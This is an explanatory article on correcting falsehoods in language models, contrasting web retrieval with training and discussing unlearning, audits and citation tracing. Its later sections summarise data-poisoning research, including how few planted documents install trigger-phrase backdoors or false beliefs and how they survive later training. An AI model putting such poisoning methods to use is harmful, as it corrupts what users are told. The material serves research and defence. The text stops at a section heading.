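# Correcting falsehoods in language models: those retrieved from the web and those learned in training

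## How a falsehood reaches a model's answer, and what counts as correcting it

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the AI summaries now shown above many search results. A model's factual answer can draw on two sources: its weights, which are the numbers set during training that hold what it has learned, and text that the system has just fetched, usually from the web, and given it to read. Engineers call this fetching retrieval.

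A false claim can enter a model's answer from a document the system fetched for that question, or from the model's weights, if the model learned it in training. The reader sees the same wrong sentence in either case, but correcting it requires changing different things, which different people control.

Eldmere, an invented town, has a charter dating from 1784. In March 2026 a travel blogger swaps two digits and gives the founding year as 1748. A few other sites copy the line.

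### Through a search engine

In its guide for site owners, Google divides the work of its search engine into crawling, indexing and serving. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, downloads the blogger's page. Google analyses the text and stores the result in its search index, from which it later picks results. It also groups pages with similar content and chooses one to represent the group, so the version of the Eldmere story that appears in results may not be the blogger's. Not every page gets through all three stages, and Google does not promise to crawl, index or show any page.

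Then someone asks when Eldmere was founded. According to Google's guide to its AI search features, the model turns the question into several related searches, the ordinary ranking systems pull relevant pages from the index, and the system writes a response based on those pages and links to them. The fetched text sits in the prompt, which is everything the model reads before it starts writing. If the blog ranks well, the answer gives 1748 and links to the blog.

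An answer can also be wrong even though the source page is correct. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) acknowledges that the system may misinterpret web content. It also describes "data voids", searches for which the web holds little good information. A search for a small town's founding date may be one, since one careless page and its copies could be most of what there is to find.

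### Through training

The blogger's page can also become training text. OpenAI runs one crawler for search and another for training, and a site owner can allow either one and block the other. If the blogger's site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl of the page for both purposes.

Developers filter the text they collect. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly documented model whose text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, came mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its developers started with 252.6 billion documents, removed spam and heavily repetitive pages, grouped the duplicates and kept the most recently crawled copy from each group. Keeping the latest copy would help with the error about Eldmere if the blogger fixed the page before the last crawl, but it would probably not catch a travel site that had reworded the claim. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026)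 reports a filter that uses a language model to score each web document for factual accuracy, among other things. Such a filter might well pass a sound-looking page with two digits swapped.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the surviving text, and each passage changes the weights slightly. The weights contain no labelled entry for Eldmere. Later training on instructions, example answers and human ratings changes how the model responds, and can add facts or teach it to decline certain questions. The great majority of providers do not change a model's weights after release, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

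The training cutoff therefore matters, because nothing published after that date is in the training text. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September. If the blogger corrects the page in July, search can pick up the right year at the next crawl, but a model with a June cutoff could still come out in September with 1748 in its weights. A new version number doesn't guarantee newer training text either. Anthropic's current model list also gives June 2026 for the successor, Claude Fable 5.2, and its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

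A single cutoff date is also only a rough guide to what a model has learned. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, notes that the pretraining data of Nemotron 3 Ultra runs to September 2025 and its later training data to May 2026. The documents it examined give no cutoff for DeepSeek, Qwen and some others. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured cutoffs by asking each model 1,713 questions about news events and looking for the dates at which its answers suddenly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, showed one drop at February 2023 and another at December 2024. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed a drop at September 2023, most of a year before its declared cutoff. A page published before a model's declared cutoff can therefore have had little effect on what the model learned.

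### Where someone could step in

Seven points on the two routes offer a chance to get rid of 1748, and each leaves something untouched.

| Point | What someone could do | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Source page | The blogger corrects the year, or the host removes the page (a takedown) | Copies on other sites; the stored version until the next crawl; every model that has already learned from the page |
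| Search index | The search company crawls the page again, or removes its entry (also a takedown) | The live page; other companies' indexes; the weights |
| Ranking | The search company puts the town archive above the blog, or hides the blog from some or all results (delisting) | The blog, still online |
| Prompt | The chatbot's maker supplies a trusted page alongside the question | The weights, and any answer given without that page |
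| Weights | The developer replaces the one fact (knowledge editing) or tries to train away the page's influence (unlearning) | The page, which the next search can fetch again |
| Output filter | The company blocks or replaces answers containing 1748 | Everything upstream, and any wording the rule does not match |
| Next model | The developer trains on text with the right year | The old model, for as long as people use it |

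The bottom row can mean a long wait. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.1 for retirement no sooner than September 2027.

Outsiders often cannot tell at which point a company has intervened. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR sent Microsoft the queries on which Bing's AI search summaries had failed. Afterwards, Bing showed no AI summaries for those queries. Microsoft might have added a filter or changed when summaries appear. Either way, Bing stopped giving the false answers but did not replace them with correct ones.

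### Telling the routes apart

One answer can use both routes. A paragraph on Eldmere might take the population from a fetched page and the founding year from the weights, with a single link at the end. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), explains that the two sources can be expected to conflict because the weights stay fixed while the world changes, and retrieval adds text without altering the weights. The fetched text is sometimes more accurate than the weights and sometimes misinformation.

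The easiest check is to switch search off and ask again. If the model still gives 1748, the error is in its weights. The first answer may still have come from the blog, though, because the blog could have been in the prompt too. The two sources can overlap in practice. When the newspaper Les Echos found the chatbot Le Chat repeating false claims about France, Le Chat's French developer, Mistral, traced the problem to assistants both with and without web search (Euronews, 2025).

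A right answer or a refusal with search off doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned a falsehood in training. Xu and colleagues note that the same weights can produce different answers when a question is reworded. A model may also refuse questions about things it has partly learned. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 46.8 per cent of questions about events between February 2023 and December 2024, but scored well above its level for later events.

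A model's citations are weaker evidence of where its answer came from than most readers would suppose. Some systems attach sources while writing and others look for them afterwards, as *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explains, so a link can point to a page that agrees with the answer but had no part in producing it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations change. They copied four words from the model's own answer into a passage it had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger; after the change it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. For that model, which has 7 billion parameters, the citation moved to the altered passage in about 14 to 15 per cent of cases on two Wikipedia-based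 question sets, 9 per cent on a third and 3 per cent on a set drawn from the wider web. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) reports an earlier version of the test, in which statements were planted in random documents and a larger model, with 104 billion parameters, cited them in 12 per cent of cases.

Dates give firmer evidence, but they can only rule training out as the source. If the first page to carry 1748 appeared after the training cutoff, the model cannot have learned the claim in training. If the page appeared earlier, the model could have learned the claim in training or retrieved it from the web. This check requires a reliable cutoff date, and the model's own answer is a poor source for it. Grok-4 gave November 2023 when asked, while its developer's declaration and the measured drop both pointed to late 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*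 recommends using the release date as the safe outer limit, because fixed weights cannot contain anything later. It can also be hard to establish when a claim first appeared. Some false claims never appeared on any website because the model made them up, so there is no page to take down. For example, gpt-oss-120b refused only about a third of the questions about events after its measured cutoff.

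Researchers who control the prompt can run a better test. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value that appeared in both a model's answer and the fetched passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a different false value, and asked again. For Eldmere, they would change 1748 to 1766 on the fetched page, and the model would then answer 1766 if it was using the page or 1748 if it was using its weights. Across six open models, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims they could classify came from the weights, and the share tended to rise with size within one family of models. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of the claims from the weights still carried a citation. Standard software for checking whether a cited passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying these claims.

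Those percentages cannot be assumed to hold for commercial chatbots. The largest model tested had about 15 billion parameters, and the result depended on how implausible the replacement was. That model's share of answers from memory was 8.5 per cent when the date moved by two to five years and 17.6 per cent when it moved by more than a century. It also often gave both values and objected that the source looked wrong, a response the test could not classify. Users of a public chatbot cannot run the test unless they control the pages it fetches.

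### Four measures of a correction

Speed is the time between someone reporting or fixing the falsehood and the answers changing. Any measurement of it needs a stated starting point, because a company that acts within a day of a complaint may have repeated the error for a year before the complaint.

Completeness is how far a correction extends beyond the question that prompted it. Someone might ask how old Eldmere is, whether it is older than a neighbouring town founded in 1760, or when it will turn 250 (in 2034, though a model still using 1748 would say 1998). The model should use the right founding year in each case, and in other languages. Google warns in its description of AI Mode that similar questions framed differently may get different responses. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English.

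Verifiability is whether anyone outside the company can confirm that the falsehood is gone and not just hidden by a filter. Anyone can check the blogger's page by opening it and reading the year. The year can't be read off the model's weights, and what would count as proof that it was deleted from them is a separate technical question.

A correction is durable if the falsehood doesn't come back. A copied page can rise in the rankings after the original disappears, further training can disturb an edit, and a new model can learn 1748 again from an old archive. Testing for durability takes time and a careful record of what else changed. NewsGuard is a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating one of its chatbot audits weeks later will probably give different results, partly because new debunks have appeared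 and partly because companies keep adjusting their systems.

### Two expectations

People commonly expect falsehoods retrieved from the web to be quick to fix and those learned in training to be slow. This is plausible because an answer can change once someone edits a page and a crawler revisits it, whereas correcting a learned falsehood requires a new model or changes to the old one's weights. OpenAI estimates that its search systems take about 24 hours to adjust after a site changes its instructions to crawlers, but that figure covers permission to appear in search, not corrections to a page's text. Publishing a correction also does not always change the answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, put questions to chatbots again after publishing its own debunks. On faked images of the Earth, Grok and one Gemini model then used the fact check to answer correctly, but two other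 Gemini models continued to give incorrect information.

The contrary view is that search keeps bringing in new falsehoods while training dilutes old ones. Its best-known evidence is NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18 per cent of responses in August 2024 and 35 per cent in August 2025. NewsGuard links the rise to the chatbots' adoption of live web search. But refusals fell from 31 per cent to zero over the same year, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) treats the greater willingness to answer and the web access as separate changes. Excluding refusals, the rate rose from about 26 per cent to 35 per cent, which is well short of doubling.

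Later evidence is more favorable to web search. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that Russian actors had shaped chatbots' answers by flooding the web with disinformation. It attributes the chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites to gaps in reliable information. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) points out that such gaps can affect training data as well as live searches.

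As for dilution, NPR reports research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others suggesting that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. That is encouraging for correcting a famous hoax with dozens of debunks, but it probably won't help with Eldmere. The only sources there are a blog post, some copies and perhaps one page in a town archive, and nobody is likely to write a fact check.

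The two expectations are compatible. A retrieved error could be easy to remove even while search brings in ten new ones, and a trained-in error could be hard to remove even while each generation of models has fewer of them.

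## What can be proved or tested after a correction

When Google removes the travel blogger's page from its search index, it can show an inspector that the entry is gone, because looking up the page's address in the index now returns nothing. People outside the company have a weaker check. They can search for the blogger's exact sentence and find that it no longer comes up, but the same would happen if Google had hidden the page from results without deleting it. Courts sometimes require only that results be hidden. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court told Google to hide certain results from searchers in member states, without necessarily requiring it to delete the stored data.

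An empty lookup shows that the line is gone from one index. Someone also has to check the travel sites that copied it, the web archives, Microsoft's index and any page text that a chatbot company has cached. This is tedious, but each check has a definite answer.

Weights have no such entry to look up, and millions of other pages changed the same numbers that the blogger's page did. Bogen and colleagues conclude that nobody can cleanly find and delete a single training example in the weights. A developer can find and delete the blog post like a database record only in the training text, before training starts. After that, "deleting" it has to mean something else, which researchers have had to define.

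### Exact and approximate unlearning

Suppose the developer wants to remove the blogger's page, which researchers would call the forget set. Under the usual definition, unlearning is exact if it gives the same result as training from scratch on everything except that page. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that two training runs on identical text end with slightly different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the text vary by chance. The definition therefore requires that unlearning, if repeated many times, produce each possible model as often as training from scratch without the page would.

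Approximate unlearning allows some slack, which researchers commonly measure with two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For every set R of possible models, both of these must hold:

> Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ
>
> Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

Here e is the constant 2.718…, e^ε is a multiplying factor, and δ is a small extra allowance. Let R be the set of models that answer "1748" when asked about Eldmere. If 1 per cent of retrained models would give that answer, and ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, then at most about 1.2 per cent of unlearned models may give it. The second line limits the opposite error, such as refusing to discuss Eldmere when a retrained model would discuss it. When ε and δ are both zero, the condition becomes exact unlearning.

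Retraining is the reference because a page that was never in the training text cannot have affected the weights. But the retrained model may still get the year wrong. If the developer drops the blog but keeps five sites that copied it, a model trained on the rest will probably still say 1748, and perfectly removing the blog's influence would preserve the error. Triantafillou and colleagues propose the word "untraining" for undoing the effect of the listed examples and "unlearning" for removing everything in the training text that carries the same idea. Correcting Eldmere's history requires unlearning in this broader sense, so somebody has to find every copy, including reworded ones.

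Even then, the model has only lost the wrong year, so it might guess or decline to answer. Bogen and colleagues mention that Virginia's privacy law gives people a right to have data corrected as well as deleted, and suggest that for a model, correction could mean retraining with the wrong data replaced by the right data. For falsehoods, correction is a more useful standard than deletion.

### What retraining costs

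*Olmo 3* puts the cost of training its 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour. The run took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, with about 47 days spent on pretraining and the stages directly after it.

Commercial models cost far more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including roughly $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. The $500 million is the relevant figure because retraining would repeat the final run but not the experiments before it. Poleg's chart of Epoch's data in *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive single run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4.

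No developer will pay to retrain a model just to correct a town's founding date. It can wait and leave the few bad pages out of the training data for its next model, which it was going to train anyway. Once someone has found those pages, excluding them adds little expense.

Some methods give an exact result with less computation, but the developer has to prepare for them before training. One is to split the training text into separate parts, train a small model on each and combine their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Another is to keep a detailed record of the training run and replay it. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) did this for the further training of existing models. Its method was to log the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, go back to a copy of the model saved before the first unwanted example, and replay the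 rest of the run with the unwanted examples blanked out. With a random 5 per cent of the examples removed, the replayed model matched a separately run reference in all 2,775,208,960 of its numbers.

The saving depends on where the unwanted pages fall in the training run. If there is one page at a random point, the developer has to replay half of the run on average. If there are six at random points, the earliest comes a seventh of the way in on average, so the developer has to replay about 86 per cent of the run. The method also can't be used on models that companies have already trained without such records.

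### Why the weights cannot prove a removal

A company might say it has retrained its model without the blog and hand over the new weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that inspecting those weights could not confirm the claim, because training can produce the same weights with or without a given item.

The argument starts from the way training averages examples. For each small batch, training calculates how every example would change the model's weights and applies the average. If a batch contains the Eldmere blog, which would raise one weight by 3, and a recipe, which would raise it by 1, the weight rises by 2. Two other pages that would each raise it by 2 would have moved it by the same amount. If the company can find such a substitute for every batch that contained the blog, its existing model could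 also have come from training without the blog. By the definition above, the model has already unlearned the page without any change to its weights.

A real substitute has to match the original batch's effect on all the weights at once, which is much harder than matching its effect on one. Thudi and colleagues prove that a match within any chosen tolerance becomes nearly certain as batches grow, if the substitute examples come from the same source as the originals. They also tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They drew many random batches without the unwanted image and kept the one whose effect came closest to the original's. The mismatch was below 0.0001, and around a millionth for suitably large batches. So a company could also forge its training log, the step-by-step record of batches and weights, to leave the blog out. Thudi and colleagues conclude that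 a company can prove only that it followed a particular procedure, and only if it designed that procedure for outsiders to check.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) has since challenged the part about forged logs. Rerunning an honestly logged training step on different hardware gives slightly different results, because computers round numbers and the order of additions varies. The paper found that these differences are often several orders of magnitude smaller than the mismatches forging leaves behind, so an inspector who reran the logged steps would catch the existing forgeries. Suliman and colleagues also suspect that finding a perfect substitute may be computationally infeasible even for very simple models, though they haven't proved it.

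This makes the log usable as evidence again, but it doesn't help someone who has only the finished weights and no steps to rerun. The inspector would also need the training text, which companies rarely hand over. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes avoiding the need to share that text by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation followed the stated rules without revealing its data.

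How much this matters depends on whom one distrusts. A company seems unlikely to forge a training log over Eldmere, but it might be tempted to over a libel or a privacy order. The proof then has to come from records the company chose to keep before the dispute began.

Engineers inside a company can at least test whether an unlearning method works in general. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) describes such a test. The auditor picks a random half of some candidate batches, trains a model with those included, applies the unlearning method to them, and then tries to guess from the finished model which batches had been included. After good unlearning, the guesses should be little better than chance. The more often they are right over repeated runs, the larger ε must be. Methods with a mathematical guarantee passed this test. Popular methods without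 one, such as training the model to do badly on the unwanted text, frequently showed an ε above 50 or 60. At 50, the factor e^ε is about five thousand billion billion, which is effectively no guarantee.

The audit can show that an unlearning method failed but not that it worked, because a low score may just mean that the guesser was poor. It also requires repeated training and unlearning, which an outsider can't do with a commercial model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran it on an image collection and the text of Shakespeare.

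### Judging the answers instead

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes data out of training, from suppression, which stops certain answers from appearing. They argue that neither can substitute for the other. A model that no longer outputs 1748 may still have it stored in its weights, and a model trained without some material can still produce it. They show that an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse could still draw a recognisable Mickey, because he appeared in people's own holiday photographs in the training set.

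Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from this. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for matching a retrained model and to call everything else suppression, editing or refusal. They worry that common tests count a failure to give the old answer as success, so a blanket refusal scores well even when a retrained model might have given a sensible reply. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, would drop the retrained model as the standard. They think people should prefer a model that saw their data but comes with a guarantee that it won't reveal it over one that never saw the data but might reveal it.

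They argue that being close to a retrained model guarantees nothing about behaviour, because a tiny change in the weights can cause a large change in the answers. That is a fair objection to measuring the distance between two sets of weights, but not to the (ε, δ) condition, which covers every set of models, including the set of models that answer 1748. They also argue that the retrained model may give the bad answer itself, which is harder to rebut.

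For false claims, Alkhatib and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. Someone who wants the right founding year mostly cares about the model's answers, whereas someone who withdrew consent for the use of their data may care whether the model was trained on it at all. But the guarantee they favour is also limited. The developer tests the system on a sample of questions and derives a bound, for example that at most 5 per cent of answers will be wrong. The bound holds only if later questions resemble the sample. If the developer sampled English questions about founding dates, the bound does not cover questions in Portuguese or a request for a poem about Eldmere's anniversary.

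### What an outsider can learn by asking

Most people can only put questions to the chatbot and count. Suppose someone asks about Eldmere 60 times after the correction and never sees 1748. That is good news, but it leaves room for a fairly common error. If the model repeats the claim with probability p each time, the chance of 60 clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^60. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.049, so at 95 per cent confidence the tester can only say that the model repeats the falsehood less than about 5 per cent of the time. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

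| How often the model really repeats the claim | Chance that 60 trials all look clean | Chance that 300 trials all look clean |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 2% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 74% |

A model that repeats a false claim 2 per cent of the time would pass the 60-question test nearly one time in three. If a million people asked, about 20,000 would receive the false claim.

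The tester also needs a count from before the correction. If 1748 appeared in only 3 per cent of the chatbot's answers then, 60 answers in a row without it would occur 16 per cent of the time even with no correction.

All of this assumes independent trials, and repeating one question 60 times tests less than asking 60 different questions. Suppose one wording in 20 always produces the false year and the rest never do. A tester who asks 60 questions will miss the error about 74 per cent of the time using six random wordings ten times each, but only about 5 per cent of the time using 60 random wordings once each. Yoon and colleagues cite several experiments in which paraphrasing a question or asking it in another language often recovered material that a model had supposedly forgotten.

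Test results also depend on how the model picks its words. Researchers often set it to choose the most probable next word every time, which makes results repeatable. *Leak@k* (2025) warns that this can hide suppressed answers that ordinary users might still see, since the answers they get involve some randomness. The first piece of a suppressed answer may be unlikely, but once it appears, the rest becomes much more probable. For Eldmere, a model that happened to write "174" would very likely write "8" next.

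Indirect questions can reveal more than direct ones. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still retains the facts that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. They question the model about related facts, keep the ones it affirms with enough confidence, and ask a second model whether the forgotten fact follows from them. They found that the usual tests overestimate how well unlearning has worked. For Eldmere, a tester might ask whether the town has celebrated its 250th anniversary yet.

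The service around the model creates two further gaps. Chatbots may tailor answers to a user's location, settings or earlier conversations, so a tester with a fresh account may not see what a regular user sees. Companies also keep adjusting their systems, often without announcing it, so answers may improve between two tests for reasons unrelated to the correction. Some developers offer fixed, dated versions of their models to programmers, which helps with repeat testing, but the consumer chatbot may behave differently.

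When a company publishes a model's weights, testers can run the model without the company's filter. They can also read off the probability it gives to "1748" after a chosen sentence, instead of estimating it by counting sampled answers. They still don't know the probability after wordings nobody has tried.

### Tracing an answer to its source

For an answer based on search, the obvious first check is the citation. It is often doubtful that the cited page produced the answer, as the tests with altered passages showed. It is simpler to check whether the page supports the claim. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an earlier audit of AI search engines in which sources fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the statements that cited them. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that Xu and others, in a 2026 audit, judged about 11 per cent of 98,020 separate claims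 to have insufficient support. The audits differ in what they counted and how, so the two figures don't establish that citations improved.

Some links can't be checked. In another audit described in that survey, Allaham and Diakopoulos could not collect the text behind 27.1 per cent of the cited links because the pages were inaccessible, gone, or not text.

A citation still helps someone trying to get the wrong year, 1748, corrected. If the cited page gives 1748, it needs fixing whether or not it caused this answer. If it gives the correct year, 1784, the error came from somewhere else or the model misread the page, and complaining to the publisher would not help.

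Answers from the weights come with no such lead. The closest substitute is a tool that searches the training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built one, *OLMoTrace*, for the Olmo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their full training data. For the largest model the tool covers, that data is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They sorted the text in advance by every possible starting point, much as a dictionary sorts words, so that the tool can find any phrase quickly. It looks for the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training text, keeps the longer and more unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. For example, when the model said that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool showed training documents with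 the same words and a link to the original web page.

Liu and colleagues caution that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer, since the model might have learned the fact from other pages that worded it differently. The search can also miss a reworded source, which is just as serious a problem for corrections. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, and for longer passages the true source no longer came first. In the same way, a search for "Eldmere was founded in 1748" could miss a travel site that wrote "Eldmere's charter, granted in 1748". Some methods estimate how much each training document influenced an answer, but Liu and colleagues think they require too much computation for trillions of tokens. The direct test would be to retrain the model without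 the suspect pages and see whether the answer changes, but retraining also takes a lot of computation.

Outsiders can't do even the word-for-word search for closed models, because it needs the complete training text, which companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish. Publishing the weights isn't enough, and most so-called open-source models come without their training data, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. An outsider can check whether the blogger's page is in Common Crawl, but not whether a particular company used that copy or filtered it out. The company could search its own data, but everyone else would have to trust the result it reported.

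## Experiments that plant falsehoods in training data

Because large AI companies keep their training text private, researchers who study how models learn falsehoods train their own models and plant false claims in the training text. They then know what the false text is and how much of it there is, and they can train a second model without it for comparison. Many of these experiments simulate an attack called data poisoning. They also help explain how models learn honest mistakes, since a model learns from false text in the same way whether its writer was careless or malicious.

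### How much false text it takes

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), on the US patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarises an experiment that Alber, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. According to TechSpot, the New York University team chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5 per cent of the documents in The Pile, a public collection of training text, touched on these topics. The researchers replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the text on one of the three fields with convincing false articles written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered text gave more misinformation about the targeted topics, and more harmful answers on medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted.

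When the team reduced the false text to 0.001 per cent of all the training data, over 7 per cent of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. A model trained without planted text also makes medical mistakes, so this figure has to be compared with that model's error rate. NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, describes the increase in the risk of medical harm as significant.

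Even 0.001 per cent of the training data can be a lot of pages. The team calculated that the same attack on the largest Llama 2 model, which learned from 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Those articles would contain 20 million tokens of false text. A determined propagandist could produce that much, but one travel blogger and a few copies of the Eldmere page would contribute far less.

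The altered models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, the standard sets of exam questions for comparing models. This is probably because an exam covers a whole field, while the planted text affects only a small part of it. In a comparison that supports this explanation, Tian and Rizoiu (2026, *Misinformation Without Triggers*) trained one copy of a model on false statements about capital cities and another on matching true statements, then gave both 14,042 questions from a broad general-knowledge test. Their scores differed by 0.31 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Both copies scored about 4 points below the original model, so even a visible drop in score would not have shown that a model had been trained on false text.

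Alber and colleagues tried to repair their models by changing the prompt and by instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and answers, but neither helped much. A screen that checks the medical phrases in an answer against a knowledge graph, a database of verified relations between, say, drugs and diseases, worked better. NYU Langone reports that in a simulation it caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. This kind of filter works only if the right answers are already in a database, so it probably couldn't check claims about the history of Eldmere.

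Quoting the dose as a percentage can mislead, because adding clean text does not necessarily dilute its effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

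This weakens the hope that larger training sets will outweigh old errors. But ordinary web pages don't contain the trigger phrase, so nothing in the clean text contradicted the planted documents, whereas every page that gives the right founding date contradicts a false one. The result therefore probably applies better to Eldmere, where hardly any pages contradict the false claim, than to a famous hoax that hundreds of pages debunk.

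### Whether later training removes it

Later training on example conversations and human ratings might remove a planted claim. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was planted text. For the experiment on false claims, they wrote conversations in which an assistant always took the same side in a comparison. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other fifty were factual, and the assistant always gave the wrong answer, for example that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

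The researchers then put the models through both usual kinds of post-training and asked about the same comparisons in new wordings. The models still favoured the planted side more than clean models did, in comparisons of facts as well as products. Model size made no clear difference to this effect. One 7-billion-parameter model replied that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave a made-up area for each.

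Zhang and colleagues also report an effect when planted text made up 0.001 per cent of the training data, but that text taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They tested false claims only at 0.1 per cent, which would be about a million tokens for each of the hundred comparisons if split evenly.

The false claims probably survived because nothing in the later training concerned rivers or printers. A planted trigger for answering harmful requests did not work after safety training, which deals with such requests directly, though the researchers also suspect that their models were too weak to learn that behaviour properly. General training on unrelated clean text may weaken a planted effect, but slowly. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text. The effect faded at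 different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the planted documents, and they could not say why.

### Planting the same claim in a prompt and in the weights

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares claims placed in a prompt with claims placed in the weights. It measures "belief depth", the degree to which a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. A deep belief affects the model's work on related tasks, persists when the model is challenged, and produces internal activity like that for a true statement.

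They invented 24 false facts of four kinds.

| Kind of false fact | Example | What the model has already learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 | News to the contrary |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it on inspection |
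| Blatant | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | A great deal of basic physics |

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They then planted the fact in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in three ways. The first was prompting. They had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts, which are standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question, and kept the one that worked best. The second was AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method that directly alters selected weights. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model further on generated news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true. They used 40,000 such documents for each fact and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, partly to stop the model from raising the subject in unrelated conversations.

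The researchers first tested whether the model would apply a planted claim when not asked about it directly. After planting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), they asked the model for smart-oven software, safety advice for a commercial bakery and an estimate of bakeries' maintenance budgets. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and unclear responses did not count.

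Prompting and document training both did well here, except on blatantly false claims, and AlphaEdit mostly failed. One planted claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices at certain mathematical ratios. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the document-trained model recommended it and cited the invented researchers. The prompted model gave almost the same answer, so a student could not have told from either reply whether the claim came from the prompt or the weights.

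After document training, models also repeated the claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. So developers can't assume that an error learned from English text will appear only in English.

### What happens under challenge

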